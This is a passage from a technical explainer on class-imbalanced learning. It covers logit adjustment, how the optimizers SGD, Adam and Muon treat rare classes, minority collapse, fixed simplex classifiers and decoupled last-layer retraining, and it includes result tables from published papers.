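Offsets alone did better than factors alone in every case, although in theory factors should do better late in training. One reason may be that the networks had not trained long enough. In a separate test on CIFAR-10-LT with factors only, training accuracy was still about 93% after 200 epochs. Adding offsets raised it to about 97% and improved balanced accuracy, but after 300 epochs the balanced accuracies with and without offsets were nearly the same. The theory also assumes fixed features, while these networks learned theirs. The combined loss's small lead is weak evidence, because Kini and colleagues tuned each loss on the test set and the combined loss had an extra parameter to tune.

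Researchers also disagree about which class should get the larger margin. Cortes and colleagues' generalised class weighting divides each example's logits by a number that depends on its class, and they recommend values near the cube root of the class's size. In the running example, the divisor for head images would be about 4.5 times that for tail images. Head images would then need the larger logit gap to reach the same loss, the reverse of what Kini and colleagues recommend.

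### One offset for every image

Logit adjustment adds the same number to a class's logit for every image. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, explain when this cannot work. In their example, a network trained on many cats and few leopards sees three images:

| Image | Probability of cat | Probability of leopard | Cat logit minus leopard logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a leopard | 56% | 44% | 0.24 |
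| Distant leopard, partly hidden | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Cat | 67% | 33% | 0.71 |

The offset in favour of "leopard" has to exceed 0.85 to correct both leopard images, but it has to stay below 0.71 to keep the cat image correct, so no single offset works.

This is consistent with the derivation from Bayes' rule. If the network's probabilities were exactly right, one offset per class would always give the best balanced prediction. The apparent conflict arises because the network's errors vary from image to image, which is likely for classes with few training examples.

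Wang and colleagues propose a method called REPAIR, which re-ranks the ten highest-scoring classes for each image. It learns an offset for each class from separate calibration data and adds a correction that depends on the competing classes. The table shows how often the true class came first, in %, counting only cases where it was among the ten:

| Method | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT | iNaturalist 2018 | GMDB (rare diseases) |
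|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.4 | 44.7 | 47.0 | 64.0 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 61.5 | 44.5 | 49.0 | 70.6 |
| τ-normalisation | 60.5 | 19.7 | 48.1 | 67.4 |
| Learned offsets | 61.8 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| REPAIR | 62.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 | 72.3 |

On ImageNet-LT, learned offsets account for about 97% of REPAIR's gain, so the conflict seems to matter little there. The image-dependent correction helped more with rare-disease diagnosis. On a second disease dataset, it raised the score from 66.2% to 85.6%, but that figure comes from only 32 cases.

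A more basic risk is that a formula based only on class sizes or weight lengths doesn't adjust for how biased a particular network is. On Places-LT, the uncorrected network already did better on the rarer 80% of classes than on the most common 20% (46.3% against 37.9%), probably because its last layer had been through a rebalancing step. Logit adjustment shifted the balance further toward the rarer classes and lowered the overall score, while τ-normalisation reduced the score on the common classes to zero. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which started from a network trained with plain softmax, the same two methods had raised average recall on Places-LT by 6.5 and 7.0 points.

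### Higher recall, lower precision

Like the losses that weaken the push on rare classes, logit adjustment can cause many false positives. In this section's first example, it labels an image "tail" although the probability of that class is only 5%. If future images have the same class frequencies as the training data and the probabilities are correct, 19 out of 20 such predictions are wrong.

*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Dong and Zhong, 2026) reports this trade-off in networks that identify cell types from gene activity. The study compared six losses on three pretrained models and three datasets, running each combination three times. Logit adjustment raised recall on rare cell types above that of cross-entropy on every dataset, for example from 61.0% to 68.5% on Zheng68K. However, it had the lowest precision on rare types, meaning that a larger share of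 its rare-type predictions were wrong than with any other loss.

Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over classes, fell on all three datasets. Logit adjustment ranked last overall on this score, behind plain cross-entropy. Weights based on the effective number of examples did best and improved both precision and recall on rare types. Dong and Zhong used default settings for every loss, so a smaller coefficient might have given logit adjustment a better balance between precision and recall.

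The post-hoc version makes such a change easy because it needs no retraining. A user who knows how common each class will be, or how serious each kind of error is, can choose the offsets accordingly. With the training-time loss, changing the coefficient during development usually means training a new network, though a trained network's logits can still be shifted afterwards.

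## How the choice of optimizer changes the argument

Under plain gradient descent, if a class's gradient is 100 times smaller, its weights move in steps that are 100 times smaller. The gradient explanation depends on this proportionality. It also holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which moves the weights along a decaying sum of past gradients. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the steps from a steady gradient eventually become ten times larger, but this factor is the same for every class. With Adam and Muon, two optimizers common in language-model training, step size is not proportional to gradient size.

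### Three updates from the same gradients

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction in the first steps, its update is

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁸. If the gradient is steady, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about η however small the gradient is. Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent, which drops the averages and moves every weight by exactly η against the sign of its gradient.

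Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It uses a singular value decomposition to split the accumulated gradient into patterns, then gives every pattern the same strength. Without momentum, Muon is spectral descent.

Consider two class rows of a larger last layer and only two features. The head row's gradient is 100 times as long as the tail row's. In the first case, the head row needs more of feature 1 and the tail row more of feature 2. In the second, both gradients lie along feature 1, which pulls the head row and pushes the tail row. With a learning rate of 1, and ignoring the other rows, the updates are:

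| | Head row | Tail row |
|---|---|---|
| **Different features** | | |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| Sign descent | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Spectral descent | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **Same feature** | | |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0) | (−0.01, 0) |
| Sign descent | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Spectral descent | (1, 0) | (−0.01, 0) |

Spectral descent equalises the singular values of the gradient matrix, but not necessarily the sizes of its rows. If two rows move along the same feature, they share a single singular direction, so the hundredfold difference between them remains. Sign descent removes the difference whether or not the rows share a feature, but it enlarges updates that push the tail class's weights away from a feature as readily as those that pull them towards it.

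### Heavy tails slow SGD but not Adam

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that class imbalance explains much of Adam's advantage in language modelling. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, so its last linear layer has one row per token. The k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so rare tokens together make up a large share of the text.

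One experiment trained GPT2-Small, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,608 tokens, and split the data into ten equal parts by token frequency. Adam reduced the loss on all ten parts. With SGD, the loss on the tenth with the rarest tokens was still higher after 15,000 steps than at the start. The validation loss showed the same pattern.

Experiments on image datasets with similar tails tested whether class imbalance causes gradient descent to fall behind Adam. One dataset combined the ten ordinary classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and 10,240 new classes of five images each. The new classes were made by adding a small barcode to copies of the digits. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which held half the data, while Adam learned both groups. The barcodes were not too hard to learn, since both optimizers reached a negligible error within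 200 steps on the barcoded images alone, where all classes are the same size. With a ResNet-18, SGD and Adam performed about equally on 10,000 ImageNet images spread evenly over 1,000 classes, but SGD fell behind on a similar number of images when the frequency of the kth class was proportional to 1/k.

The effect appears even in a linear softmax classifier with random inputs unrelated to the labels, but only if the inputs overlap. When the inputs were nearly perpendicular, gradient descent fitted rare and common classes at similar speeds. Most of these experiments used the full dataset at every step, which rules out mini-batch noise as the cause. Normalising the length of the whole gradient helped less than taking the sign of each entry, so the relative sizes of the entries matter more than the overall step size.

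Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, simplified the problem further by giving every token the same feature vector, so the classifier can learn only how common each token is. The gradient on its logits is then the predicted probabilities minus the token frequencies, which is the same as the gradient on the biases of a last linear layer. The gap between SGD and sign descent remained. With K classes and uniform starting probabilities, the gradient on a rare class's logit is at most 1/K. In the running example of 900 head, 90 middle and 10 tail images, gradient descent lowers the tail bias quickly because there are only three classes. With 10,000 classes, gradient descent can take a long time just to learn that a class is rare.

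Longer training or careful tuning can reduce SGD's disadvantage. Kunstner and colleagues found that gradient descent fitted all classes in two of their test problems when they ran it for 10,000 steps. Yadav and colleagues cite later work in which carefully tuned SGD performed similarly to Adam with small batches.

### Gradient, curvature and class size

A simple quadratic problem shows why one learning rate cannot suit classes of very different sizes. Give each class its own weight w_k and the loss w_k²/2, and minimise the average of these losses weighted by class frequency. After t steps of gradient descent, the weight is

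w_k(t) = (1 − η π_k)^t w_k(0)

In the running example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/0.9 solves the head class in one step. The middle class needs about 7 steps to halve its weight, and the tail class needs 62. A much larger learning rate would speed up the tail class but make the head class unstable. Sign descent moves all three weights by the same amount at each step.

In this problem, the gradient and the curvature (the second derivative) are both proportional to π_k. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, so class frequency cancels, and dividing by the size of the gradient has a similar effect. Kunstner and colleagues show how the same relationship can arise in a softmax classifier. For one example, the second derivatives with respect to w_k are p_k(1 − p_k) times products of features. Suppose the network gives class k a probability of p on the class's own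 examples and close to 1/K on all others. Then, approximately,

size of the class-row gradient ≈ π_k (1 − p) ‖μ_k‖

curvature ≈ π_k p(1 − p) × (average squared length of the class's feature vectors)

This correlation appears in measurements of GPT2-Small's last layer during training, but not at the start, when the curvature is the same for every class. The derivation also requires the class's frequency, π_k, to be well above the average of 1/K, so it does not cover the rarest classes.

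A further theorem covers the case where all examples of a class are identical and different classes are perpendicular. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss of class k falls in proportion to 1/(π_k t), so a class 100 times as rare takes about 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on π_k. This setting favours sign descent because each class has its own feature.

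If imbalance slows SGD, class weights should help. Weighting each class by 1/√π_k improved SGD on all four problems tested, even when measured by the unweighted training loss. Weights of 1/π_k helped on two problems but could do worse than no weights on the other two. Neither weighting improved the unweighted training loss under Adam, though class weights could still raise balanced accuracy.

Other evidence points to the last layer in particular. Kunstner and colleagues saw the same gap between gradient descent and Adam when they trained only the last layer of a small language model. They also cite work in which SGD matched Adam's performance on language models as long as Adam still trained the last layer and the normalisation parameters.

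### When nobody knows which examples are rare

Class sizes are known in a labelled dataset, but a class can contain rare subgroups that nobody has labelled. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, study this case. They write the training loss as L = L₀ + L₁, where L₀ comes from a minority and L₁ from the majority, and the optimizer has access only to L. Any split is admissible if the minority's gradient stays below a cap:

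‖∇L₀(θ)‖ ≤ ψ(‖θ‖ + D)

Here θ contains all the weights, D is a constant, and ψ is smaller for smaller minorities. While the norm of the full gradient exceeds this cap, a small gradient descent step lowers the majority's loss under every admissible split. The entry time is when training first leaves this region. Outside the region, at least one possible minority's loss falls while the majority's loss rises, but training can later return to the region.

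The entry time depends on how fast an optimizer moves as the gradient shrinks. Gradient descent lowers the loss at a rate of ‖∇L‖², which is at least (ψD)² before entry. The loss cannot fall below its minimum L*, so

entry time ≤ (L_start − L*) / (ψD)²

Sign and spectral descent don't slow down as the gradient shrinks, and their bounds grow only as 1/ψ. The bound for Newton's method, which requires too much computation for large networks, grows as log(1/ψ). Making ψ 100 times smaller multiplies the bound for gradient descent by 10,000 and the bounds for sign and spectral descent by 100, but adds only 4.6 to the bound for Newton's method.

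Lezane and colleagues caution that comparing upper bounds does not prove that one optimizer enters earlier on a given problem. The time scales also depend on the learning rate. They surveyed published learning rates and found a range of about 20-fold for image classification but about 700-fold for language models, and the latter could hide a hundredfold difference between bounds. Also, the minority that starts to benefit at the entry time may not be the one that matters.

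In linear regression with d features, the bounds suggest that the ratio of gradient descent's entry time to sign descent's should grow as √d/ψ. The measured ratio grew as d^0.65/ψ^0.90 on one dataset and as d^0.51/ψ^0.37 on another. The dependence on d fits the bounds well, but the dependence on ψ in the second dataset is much weaker than they suggest.

For neural networks, they compared accuracies during training instead. In CIFAR-10, they made cars rare. In Covertype, a table of forest data, the task was to tell lodgepole pine from all other cover types, and aspen, with 1.6% of the examples, was the hidden minority. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. The figures are average accuracies during training, in %:

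| Dataset | Group | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (first 30 iterations) | Minority | 86.0 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| | Majority | 92.9 | 95.5 | 98.4 |
| Covertype | Minority | 51.4 | 63.9 | – |
| | Majority | 88.3 | 91.0 | – |

The minority gains most in both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the advantage is brief, since both groups reached 99% accuracy after iteration 40.

A third test used GPT-2, with the rarest 5% of tokens as the minority. The minority loss rose throughout 2,000 steps of SGD, but with AdamW and Muon it rose at first and then fell. SGD may have been at a disadvantage because its learning rate was 0.02, while the paper's survey lists about 0.1 for SGD with momentum on a model of similar size.

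### Muon and rare items

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, trained ResNets on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the large classes had 20 times as many images as the small ones. Muon reached higher test accuracy on the small classes than sign descent with momentum or normalised gradient descent with momentum, especially early in training. Accuracy on the large classes was similar. In other tests, Adam did about as well as Muon on photographs of faces and better on pairs of sentences, so Muon's advantage over Adam is less consistent than its advantage over SGD.

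*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tested rare facts instead of rare classes. They trained a language model on made-up biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. SGD, Adam and Muon all learned the facts about people who appeared often. For people who appeared rarely, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did better than Adam. They also prove that, for perpendicular feature vectors of equal length, the first step of spectral descent treats common and rare facts almost equally. Sign descent does so only for some choices of these vectors, because its step depends on which individual features the vectors use.

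However, the experiment provides little evidence about the last linear layer. In standard Muon, Adam still trains that layer, and the gain came mainly from the feed-forward layers and part of the attention layers.

### What still works under Adam

Adam divides m by √v, and multiplying all gradients on one class row by a constant multiplies both by that constant, so Adam's step hardly changes. The row rescaling in He's *Gradient Reweighting* should therefore have little effect with Adam, because its factors change slowly once training is under way. The overall scale of the class weights also matters little with Adam, although it changes the step size under SGD.

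Rebalancing can still change Adam's step if it changes the ratio of pull to push. Suppose one weight in a tail row gets a steady pull of 2 and a push of 3. Multiplying both by 10 leaves Adam's step unchanged, but doubling only the pull reverses it. Class weights, logit adjustment and the losses that weaken the push all change this ratio. Without rebalancing, the first step of sign descent in the running example lowers the tail class's bias by the full learning rate. With inverse-frequency weights or logit adjustment, the gradient on that bias is zero, so the bias doesn't change.

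Mini-batches make the cancellation less complete for rare classes. If a weight has a gradient of 1 in a share q of the mini-batches and 0 in the rest, then m averages q and √v is about √q, so the average step is about √q times the learning rate. The smallest class in the severe version of CIFAR-100-LT appears in about 6% of mini-batches of 128 images. Its pull produces about 24% of a full step, which is more than the 6% under SGD but still a disadvantage. Even with Adam, Zhao and Thrampoulidis's digit classifier learned to tell the minority digits apart last.

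### Faster learning and a fairer boundary

An optimizer that learns every class at the same speed still minimises the same loss. In the linear model that Vasudeva and colleagues analyse, with squared error and classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, gradient descent and spectral descent both end with class pattern strengths of about 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62, respectively. Spectral descent has the lower balanced loss early in training, but this advantage depends on stopping early because the final solution favours common classes.

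If a network's probabilities are exactly right, they reflect the class frequencies of the training data regardless of the optimizer, so maximising balanced accuracy still requires class weights, logit adjustment or some other change to the training objective. When a network can fit every training example, the optimizer can affect the final boundary because gradient descent, sign descent and spectral descent maximise different kinds of margin, but none of these margins is defined in terms of class sizes.

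Most published results on long-tailed image benchmarks come from SGD with momentum, where gradient size affects step size. These results may not carry over to transformers, which researchers usually fine-tune with AdamW. A loss that helps under SGD mainly by enlarging the steps for the weight rows of rare classes could lose much of its benefit under AdamW, while one that shifts the decision boundary should keep more of it.

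## Learned features and the gap between training and test accuracy

Most of the formulas so far treat the feature vector h as fixed. In a real network, training updates the backbone, which changes h at every step. The gradient for this update depends on the last layer's weight vectors, so unequal weight vectors also affect the features.

### What the last layer passes back

For one training example, the gradient with respect to the features is

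∂ℓ/∂h = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k

The gradient on the features h contains the same residuals as the gradient on the weight vectors, but each residual multiplies w_k instead of h. Gradient descent pulls the features towards the true class's weight vector with strength 1 − p_y and pushes them away from each wrong class's vector with strength p_k. It makes these changes by updating the backbone's weights, using the chain rule. All images share those weights, so training on one image also moves the features of others.

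How strongly a training update pushes or pulls an image's features depends on the lengths of the weight vectors. If a network confidently mistakes a tail image for a head class whose weight vector is three times as long as the tail class's, the update pushes the features away from the head vector three times as strongly as it pulls them towards the tail vector.

The direction of the gradient reaching the backbone also matters. In the running example of 900 head, 90 middle and 10 tail images, suppose the last layer starts at zero and the learning rate is small. The first step passes no gradient to the backbone because every w_k is zero. After that step, the weight vectors still sum to zero and the probabilities are still nearly uniform, so the gradient moves each image's features along its class's weight vector. The middle and tail weight vectors both point mainly away from the head images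 and are only 17 degrees apart, so the backbone starts by separating both classes from the head class and does little to separate them from each other.

Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021), in *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, measured the gradient on features from an intermediate layer of a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. The average gradient per image was much larger for the smallest class than for the largest, as expected if the network misclassifies most images in the smallest class. They also cite earlier work in which the feature vectors of large and small classes came to differ in length. Such differences affect the last layer's gradients, because the gradient on each weight vector is proportional to the feature vector h.

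### Minority collapse

Training on balanced data approaches a symmetrical arrangement called neural collapse, in which the directions of the K classes form a simplex equiangular tight frame. The vectors in this frame are equally long, and the cosine between any two is −1/(K−1), which is the widest equal spacing possible. With three classes, the directions are 120 degrees apart, and with 1,000 they are almost perpendicular.

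Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied what happens to this arrangement on imbalanced data. Their model keeps the last layer but replaces the backbone with one freely adjustable feature vector per training image. It minimises the average cross-entropy under two limits:

(1/K) Σ_k ‖w_k‖² ≤ E_W

(1/K) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i ‖h_ki‖² ≤ E_H

Here h_ki is the feature vector of image i in class k. The limits stand in for weight decay.

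Fang and colleagues proved that with equal class sizes, the best solution is neural collapse. They then gave some classes many images and the others few. As the imbalance ratio rose, the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors shrank, and above a finite threshold the vectors became identical, which they call minority collapse. They found this threshold numerically and proved collapse only in the limit of an infinite ratio. Tighter constraints on the weight and feature norms lower the threshold, so stronger weight decay should cause collapse at a milder imbalance.

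The same thing happened in real networks. Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks for 350 epochs on two datasets of small images, keeping three, five or seven of the ten classes large. At high imbalance ratios, the rare classes' weight vectors became parallel and equally long. For any given image, such a network gives all rare classes the same probability, so it cannot classify even its rare training images correctly.

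Merging the rare classes' weight vectors raises the average loss very little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose seven classes have 5,000 images each and three have 5 each. If the network recognises that an image belongs to one of the rare classes but gives each of the three a probability of 1/3, its loss on that image is log 3 ≈ 1.1. Rare images make up 0.04% of the data, so telling the three classes apart perfectly would lower the average loss by only about 0.0005. When the total length of the weight vectors is limited, using that length to separate the common classes lowers the loss more.

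*Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains the collapse through gradients instead. Images from common classes push all the rare classes' weight vectors in nearly the same direction, and the pull from rare-class images is too weak to separate them. This describes the start of training well, but the push fades once the network has learned which classes are rare. Without a limit on the weights, images the network confuses would keep producing large residuals until their classes' vectors moved apart. The shared push can therefore explain why rare classes separate late, but permanent collapse also seems to need regularisation.

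In another experiment, Fang and colleagues kept five or six training images in each rare class and increased only the number of images in the large classes. When the large classes were 1,000 times the size of the rare ones, test accuracy on the rare classes fell. This is good evidence that imbalance can reduce accuracy on rare classes, apart from the effect of having few images.

### Fixing the last layer in advance

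If the best arrangement of the last layer's weight vectors is known, the network does not have to learn it. Yang and colleagues set the vectors to a randomly rotated simplex equiangular tight frame and train only the backbone. Because these vectors stay fixed, those of rare classes cannot merge or become shorter than those of common classes.

They prove that in a layer-peeled model with this fixed layer, every feature vector ends up aligned with its own class's weight vector, whatever the class sizes. This happens because, with the layer's weights fixed and the features free to vary, the loss on each image depends only on that image's features. Class sizes change how much each image's loss counts, but not which features minimize that loss. A real backbone can't adjust each image's features independently because it computes all features with the same weights, and head images still dominate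 the updates to those weights.

K equally spaced directions also require at least K − 1 feature dimensions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048, which is enough for ImageNet-LT but not for the 8,142 classes of iNaturalist 2018.

With the right directions already in place, Yang and colleagues argue that the push on the features is unnecessary and can even point the wrong way. For weight and feature vectors of length 1, their alternative to cross-entropy is

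ℓ = ½ (w_y · h − 1)²

The loss's gradient with respect to the features h is −(1 − cos θ) w_y, where θ is the angle between h and the true class's vector w_y. This gradient only pulls h toward w_y. The reported results show higher accuracy and faster convergence on several imbalanced datasets, whereas earlier work with the same kind of fixed layer had found no benefit beyond saved computation.

But aiming for neural collapse does not reliably help rare classes. In the ImageNet-LT comparison by Zhu and colleagues, DisA, a 2024 method based on neural collapse, reached 44.8% accuracy overall and 7.3% on tail classes, while plain softmax reached 44.9% and 8.8%. CAL, which lets each class collapse to several centres, reached 49.7% overall, about the same as τ-normalisation.

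*Space Alignment Matters* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2026) found that methods which restore equal spacing between classes can still leave a large angle between each class's mean features and its weight vector. This misalignment may partly explain the gap between training and test accuracy. The paper models features as the class mean plus random noise of size σ. When the noise is small, the probability of an error behaves like exp(−β/σ²), and a misalignment of α degrees multiplies the best possible β by at most cos² α. At 45 degrees, β is at most half as large, so an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 would rise to roughly 1 in 100 or higher.

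Proposed remedies for misalignment include a penalty on the angle between each weight vector and its class mean, and a rule that rotates the vector towards the mean. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy, and reversing its sign lowered accuracy. But the angle was about the same for head, medium and tail classes, so misalignment may reduce accuracy in general without explaining why tail classes do worse.

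*Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) questions whether the features of every class should collapse to a single point. Its method lets head classes collapse but preserves some variety among the features of each tail class. It also combines a fixed last layer, whose class vectors are equally spaced, with larger margins for tail classes. This approach is plausible because mapping a class's only five training images to one point gives little information about where a sixth should go.

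### Decoupled training

*Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) directly tests whether the features or the last layer is at fault. Its main method first trains the whole network with cross-entropy on the raw, imbalanced data. It then freezes the backbone, resets the last layer to random weights and trains that layer for 10 epochs on mini-batches sampled equally from every class.

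The table shows the accuracy of a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet, on ImageNet-LT (in %):

| Part trained with balanced sampling | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Whole network, from the start | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Whole network, second stage only | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Same, with a tenth of the learning rate | 61.9 | 45.6 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
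| Last block of the backbone and last layer, second stage | 61.4 | 45.8 | 24.5 | 48.9 |
| Last layer only, second stage | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Retraining the last layer alone worked best, so the frozen features must have held information about tail classes that the original last layer did not use. Training the backbone on the balanced mini-batches as well made the result worse, probably because those batches repeated the same few tail images.

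Two simpler classifiers support this conclusion. One has no trained weights and assigns each image to the class whose mean training features are closest. It reached 47.3%, better than the original layer. The other keeps the direction of every weight vector and learns only one scaling factor per class, which adds 1,000 parameters, while full retraining adjusts about two million. It reached 49.9%.

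The success of rescaling also suggests that minority collapse had not gone far in these networks. Rescaling could not separate tail classes whose weight vectors pointed in the same direction, but it raised tail accuracy on Places-LT from 8.2% to 28.6%, so the directions must already have differed in useful ways.

Kang and colleagues compared ways of sampling the same imbalanced images and found that natural sampling gave the best features. They conclude that data imbalance "might not be an issue" for learning good features. This goes further than their experiments show, because they did not compare these features with features from an equally large balanced dataset. Even after retraining, tail accuracy was less than half of head accuracy.

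Better features still help considerably. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Balanced Softmax reached 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet-LT. Adding contrastive learning, which trains the backbone to give images of the same class similar features, raised this to 56.2%. Head accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.0% and tail accuracy from 29.4% to 36.3%. The overall gain is about as large as the gain from retraining the last layer, though part of it may come from differences in the training schedules.

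### A second stage after Balanced Softmax

Decoupled training starts from a network trained with plain cross-entropy. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) asked whether retraining still helps if the first stage already corrects for class frequency. They trained the network with Balanced Softmax, then froze the backbone and trained the last layer for another 40 epochs. Each second-stage mini-batch contained up to 16 classes with 8 images each. The last layer scales all weight and feature vectors to the same length, so it compares only their directions.

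These are the average accuracies over three runs, in %, with an imbalance ratio of 100 for CIFAR-100-LT:

| Dataset | Method | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | Balanced Softmax | 61.9 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 40.7 |
| | With retraining | 57.2 | 41.0 | 25.1 | 41.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | Balanced Softmax | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| | With retraining | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
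| Places-LT | Balanced Softmax | 36.8 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| | With retraining | 26.2 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

Tail accuracy rose in all eight tested combinations of dataset and imbalance ratio, by 4.5 to 14.0 points. The largest gain, on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 200, varied from 5 to 21 points between runs. Overall accuracy changed much less, and on ImageNet-LT it fell by 1.6 points. The tail figures are not comparable with those of Kang and colleagues because the tail seems to be defined differently. Overall accuracy in this table is almost exactly the plain average of the three groups' accuracies, so each group seems to contain a third of the classes. The usual thresholds put only 136 of ImageNet-LT's 1,000 classes in the tail.

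Terven and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that part of the remaining tail error lies in the last layer. But the method corrects for class frequency twice, because its mini-batches make all classes equally common while its loss still adjusts for their original frequencies. Ren and colleagues had warned that this combination overcorrects, and on Places-LT the retrained network does better on tail classes than on head classes. Terven and colleagues did not try another loss in the second stage, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better weight vectors and how much from a stronger preference for rare classes.

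### Fitting rare images without recognising new ones

A network can also learn its rare training images and still fail on new ones. In the CIFAR-10-LT experiment by Ye and colleagues, the network first assigned most images of the smallest class to larger classes. Its accuracy on that class's 50 training images approached 100% only near the end of training.

Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, found the same order with Adam on most of 30 two-class tabular datasets. Majority-class accuracy reached 99% within three epochs, while minority-class accuracy usually fell to zero before it rose. The networks eventually fitted both classes but did worse on the minority class in testing.

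The overlap between classes and the absolute number of rare examples matter as well as the imbalance ratio. One dataset had a ratio of 110, but its classes were so clearly separated that the network learned both at the same speed and recognised new examples of both. Another had a ratio of 111 and about 1,290 minority examples. The network learned this minority more slowly than the majority, but its accuracy on the minority never collapsed at the start of training. Minority accuracy did collapse on a dataset with a much lower ratio but only seven minority examples.

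Ye and colleagues connect late fitting with feature deviation, a mismatch between the features of a class's training images and those of its test images. For a rare class, the two groups can occupy different regions of feature space, so a boundary that separates the training images perfectly can misclassify many of the test images. They attribute part of the mismatch to the large gradients on misclassified rare images, which push the features of those particular images further than necessary.

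To test this, they slowed down the learning of large classes. During training, they mixed the intermediate features of an image from a large class with those of another image in the mini-batch but kept the first image's label. This made images from large classes harder to fit, so the model learned the classes at more similar speeds. The gap between the classes' feature gradients narrowed, and feature deviation shrank. The result supports their explanation, although mixing features can also reduce overfitting for other reasons.

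Large networks do not always fit the training images from rare, or tail, classes. Zhu and colleagues trained a plain softmax network on ImageNet-LT, and it correctly classified fewer than a fifth of the tail images in its training set and about half that share of new tail images.

Rebalancing can make a network fit its rare training images without making it recognise new ones equally well. The table shows results from Zhu and colleagues on Places-LT for two strengths of logit adjustment during training (recall in %):

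| Coefficient | Images | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Training | 83.3 | 85.4 | 83.8 |
| | Test | 35.5 | 29.7 | 23.8 |
| 1.6 | Training | 76.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| | Test | 31.2 | 29.7 | 29.4 |

With a coefficient of 1.2, the network recognised head and tail classes equally well on the training images, but on test images the tail classes were still almost 12 points behind. A coefficient of 1.6 nearly closed that gap, but only by making training recall 10 points higher for tail classes than for head classes. Coefficients above 1 compensate for the larger drop from training to test recall in tail classes, which may be one reason why they sometimes work better than theory suggests.

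### Why balanced gradients cannot add variety

The pull on a class's weight vector is a weighted sum of the feature vectors of its own training images, so a class with five images has only five vectors to combine. A larger class weight makes the sum longer, and a difficulty weight changes how much each vector contributes, but neither adds a new vector. The backbone has the same limitation, because it learns what the class looks like only from those five images.

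The class mean shows how much this matters. Suppose the features of a class vary around their true mean with total variance V, and the training images are an independent sample. The average of n feature vectors then misses the true mean by an expected squared distance of

V / n

The expected error is V/5 for a class with five images and V/500 for a class with 500. Giving each of the five images 100 times the weight, or showing it 100 times as often, makes the two classes count equally in the loss, but the expected error is still V/5. Mustapha and colleagues saw this limit when they repeated minority examples until the classes were balanced. Minority test accuracy improved but remained poor on the most imbalanced datasets, and much of the gain came from giving up majority accuracy.

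Synthetic examples help a rare class only if they resemble the real examples it lacks. Terven and colleagues tried to improve their retrained last layer by adding synthetic feature vectors near the boundary between each image's class and the strongest competing class. On CIFAR-100-LT, tail accuracy fell from 25.1% to 20.7%. They suggest this happened because the strongest competitor of a tail image is usually a head class, so the synthetic vectors lay close to head images and pulled the tail class's weight vector in the wrong direction.

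Pretraining on other data is a more promising source of variety, and may explain why tail classes gained the most on ImageNet-LT when Chen and Su fine-tuned foundation models.
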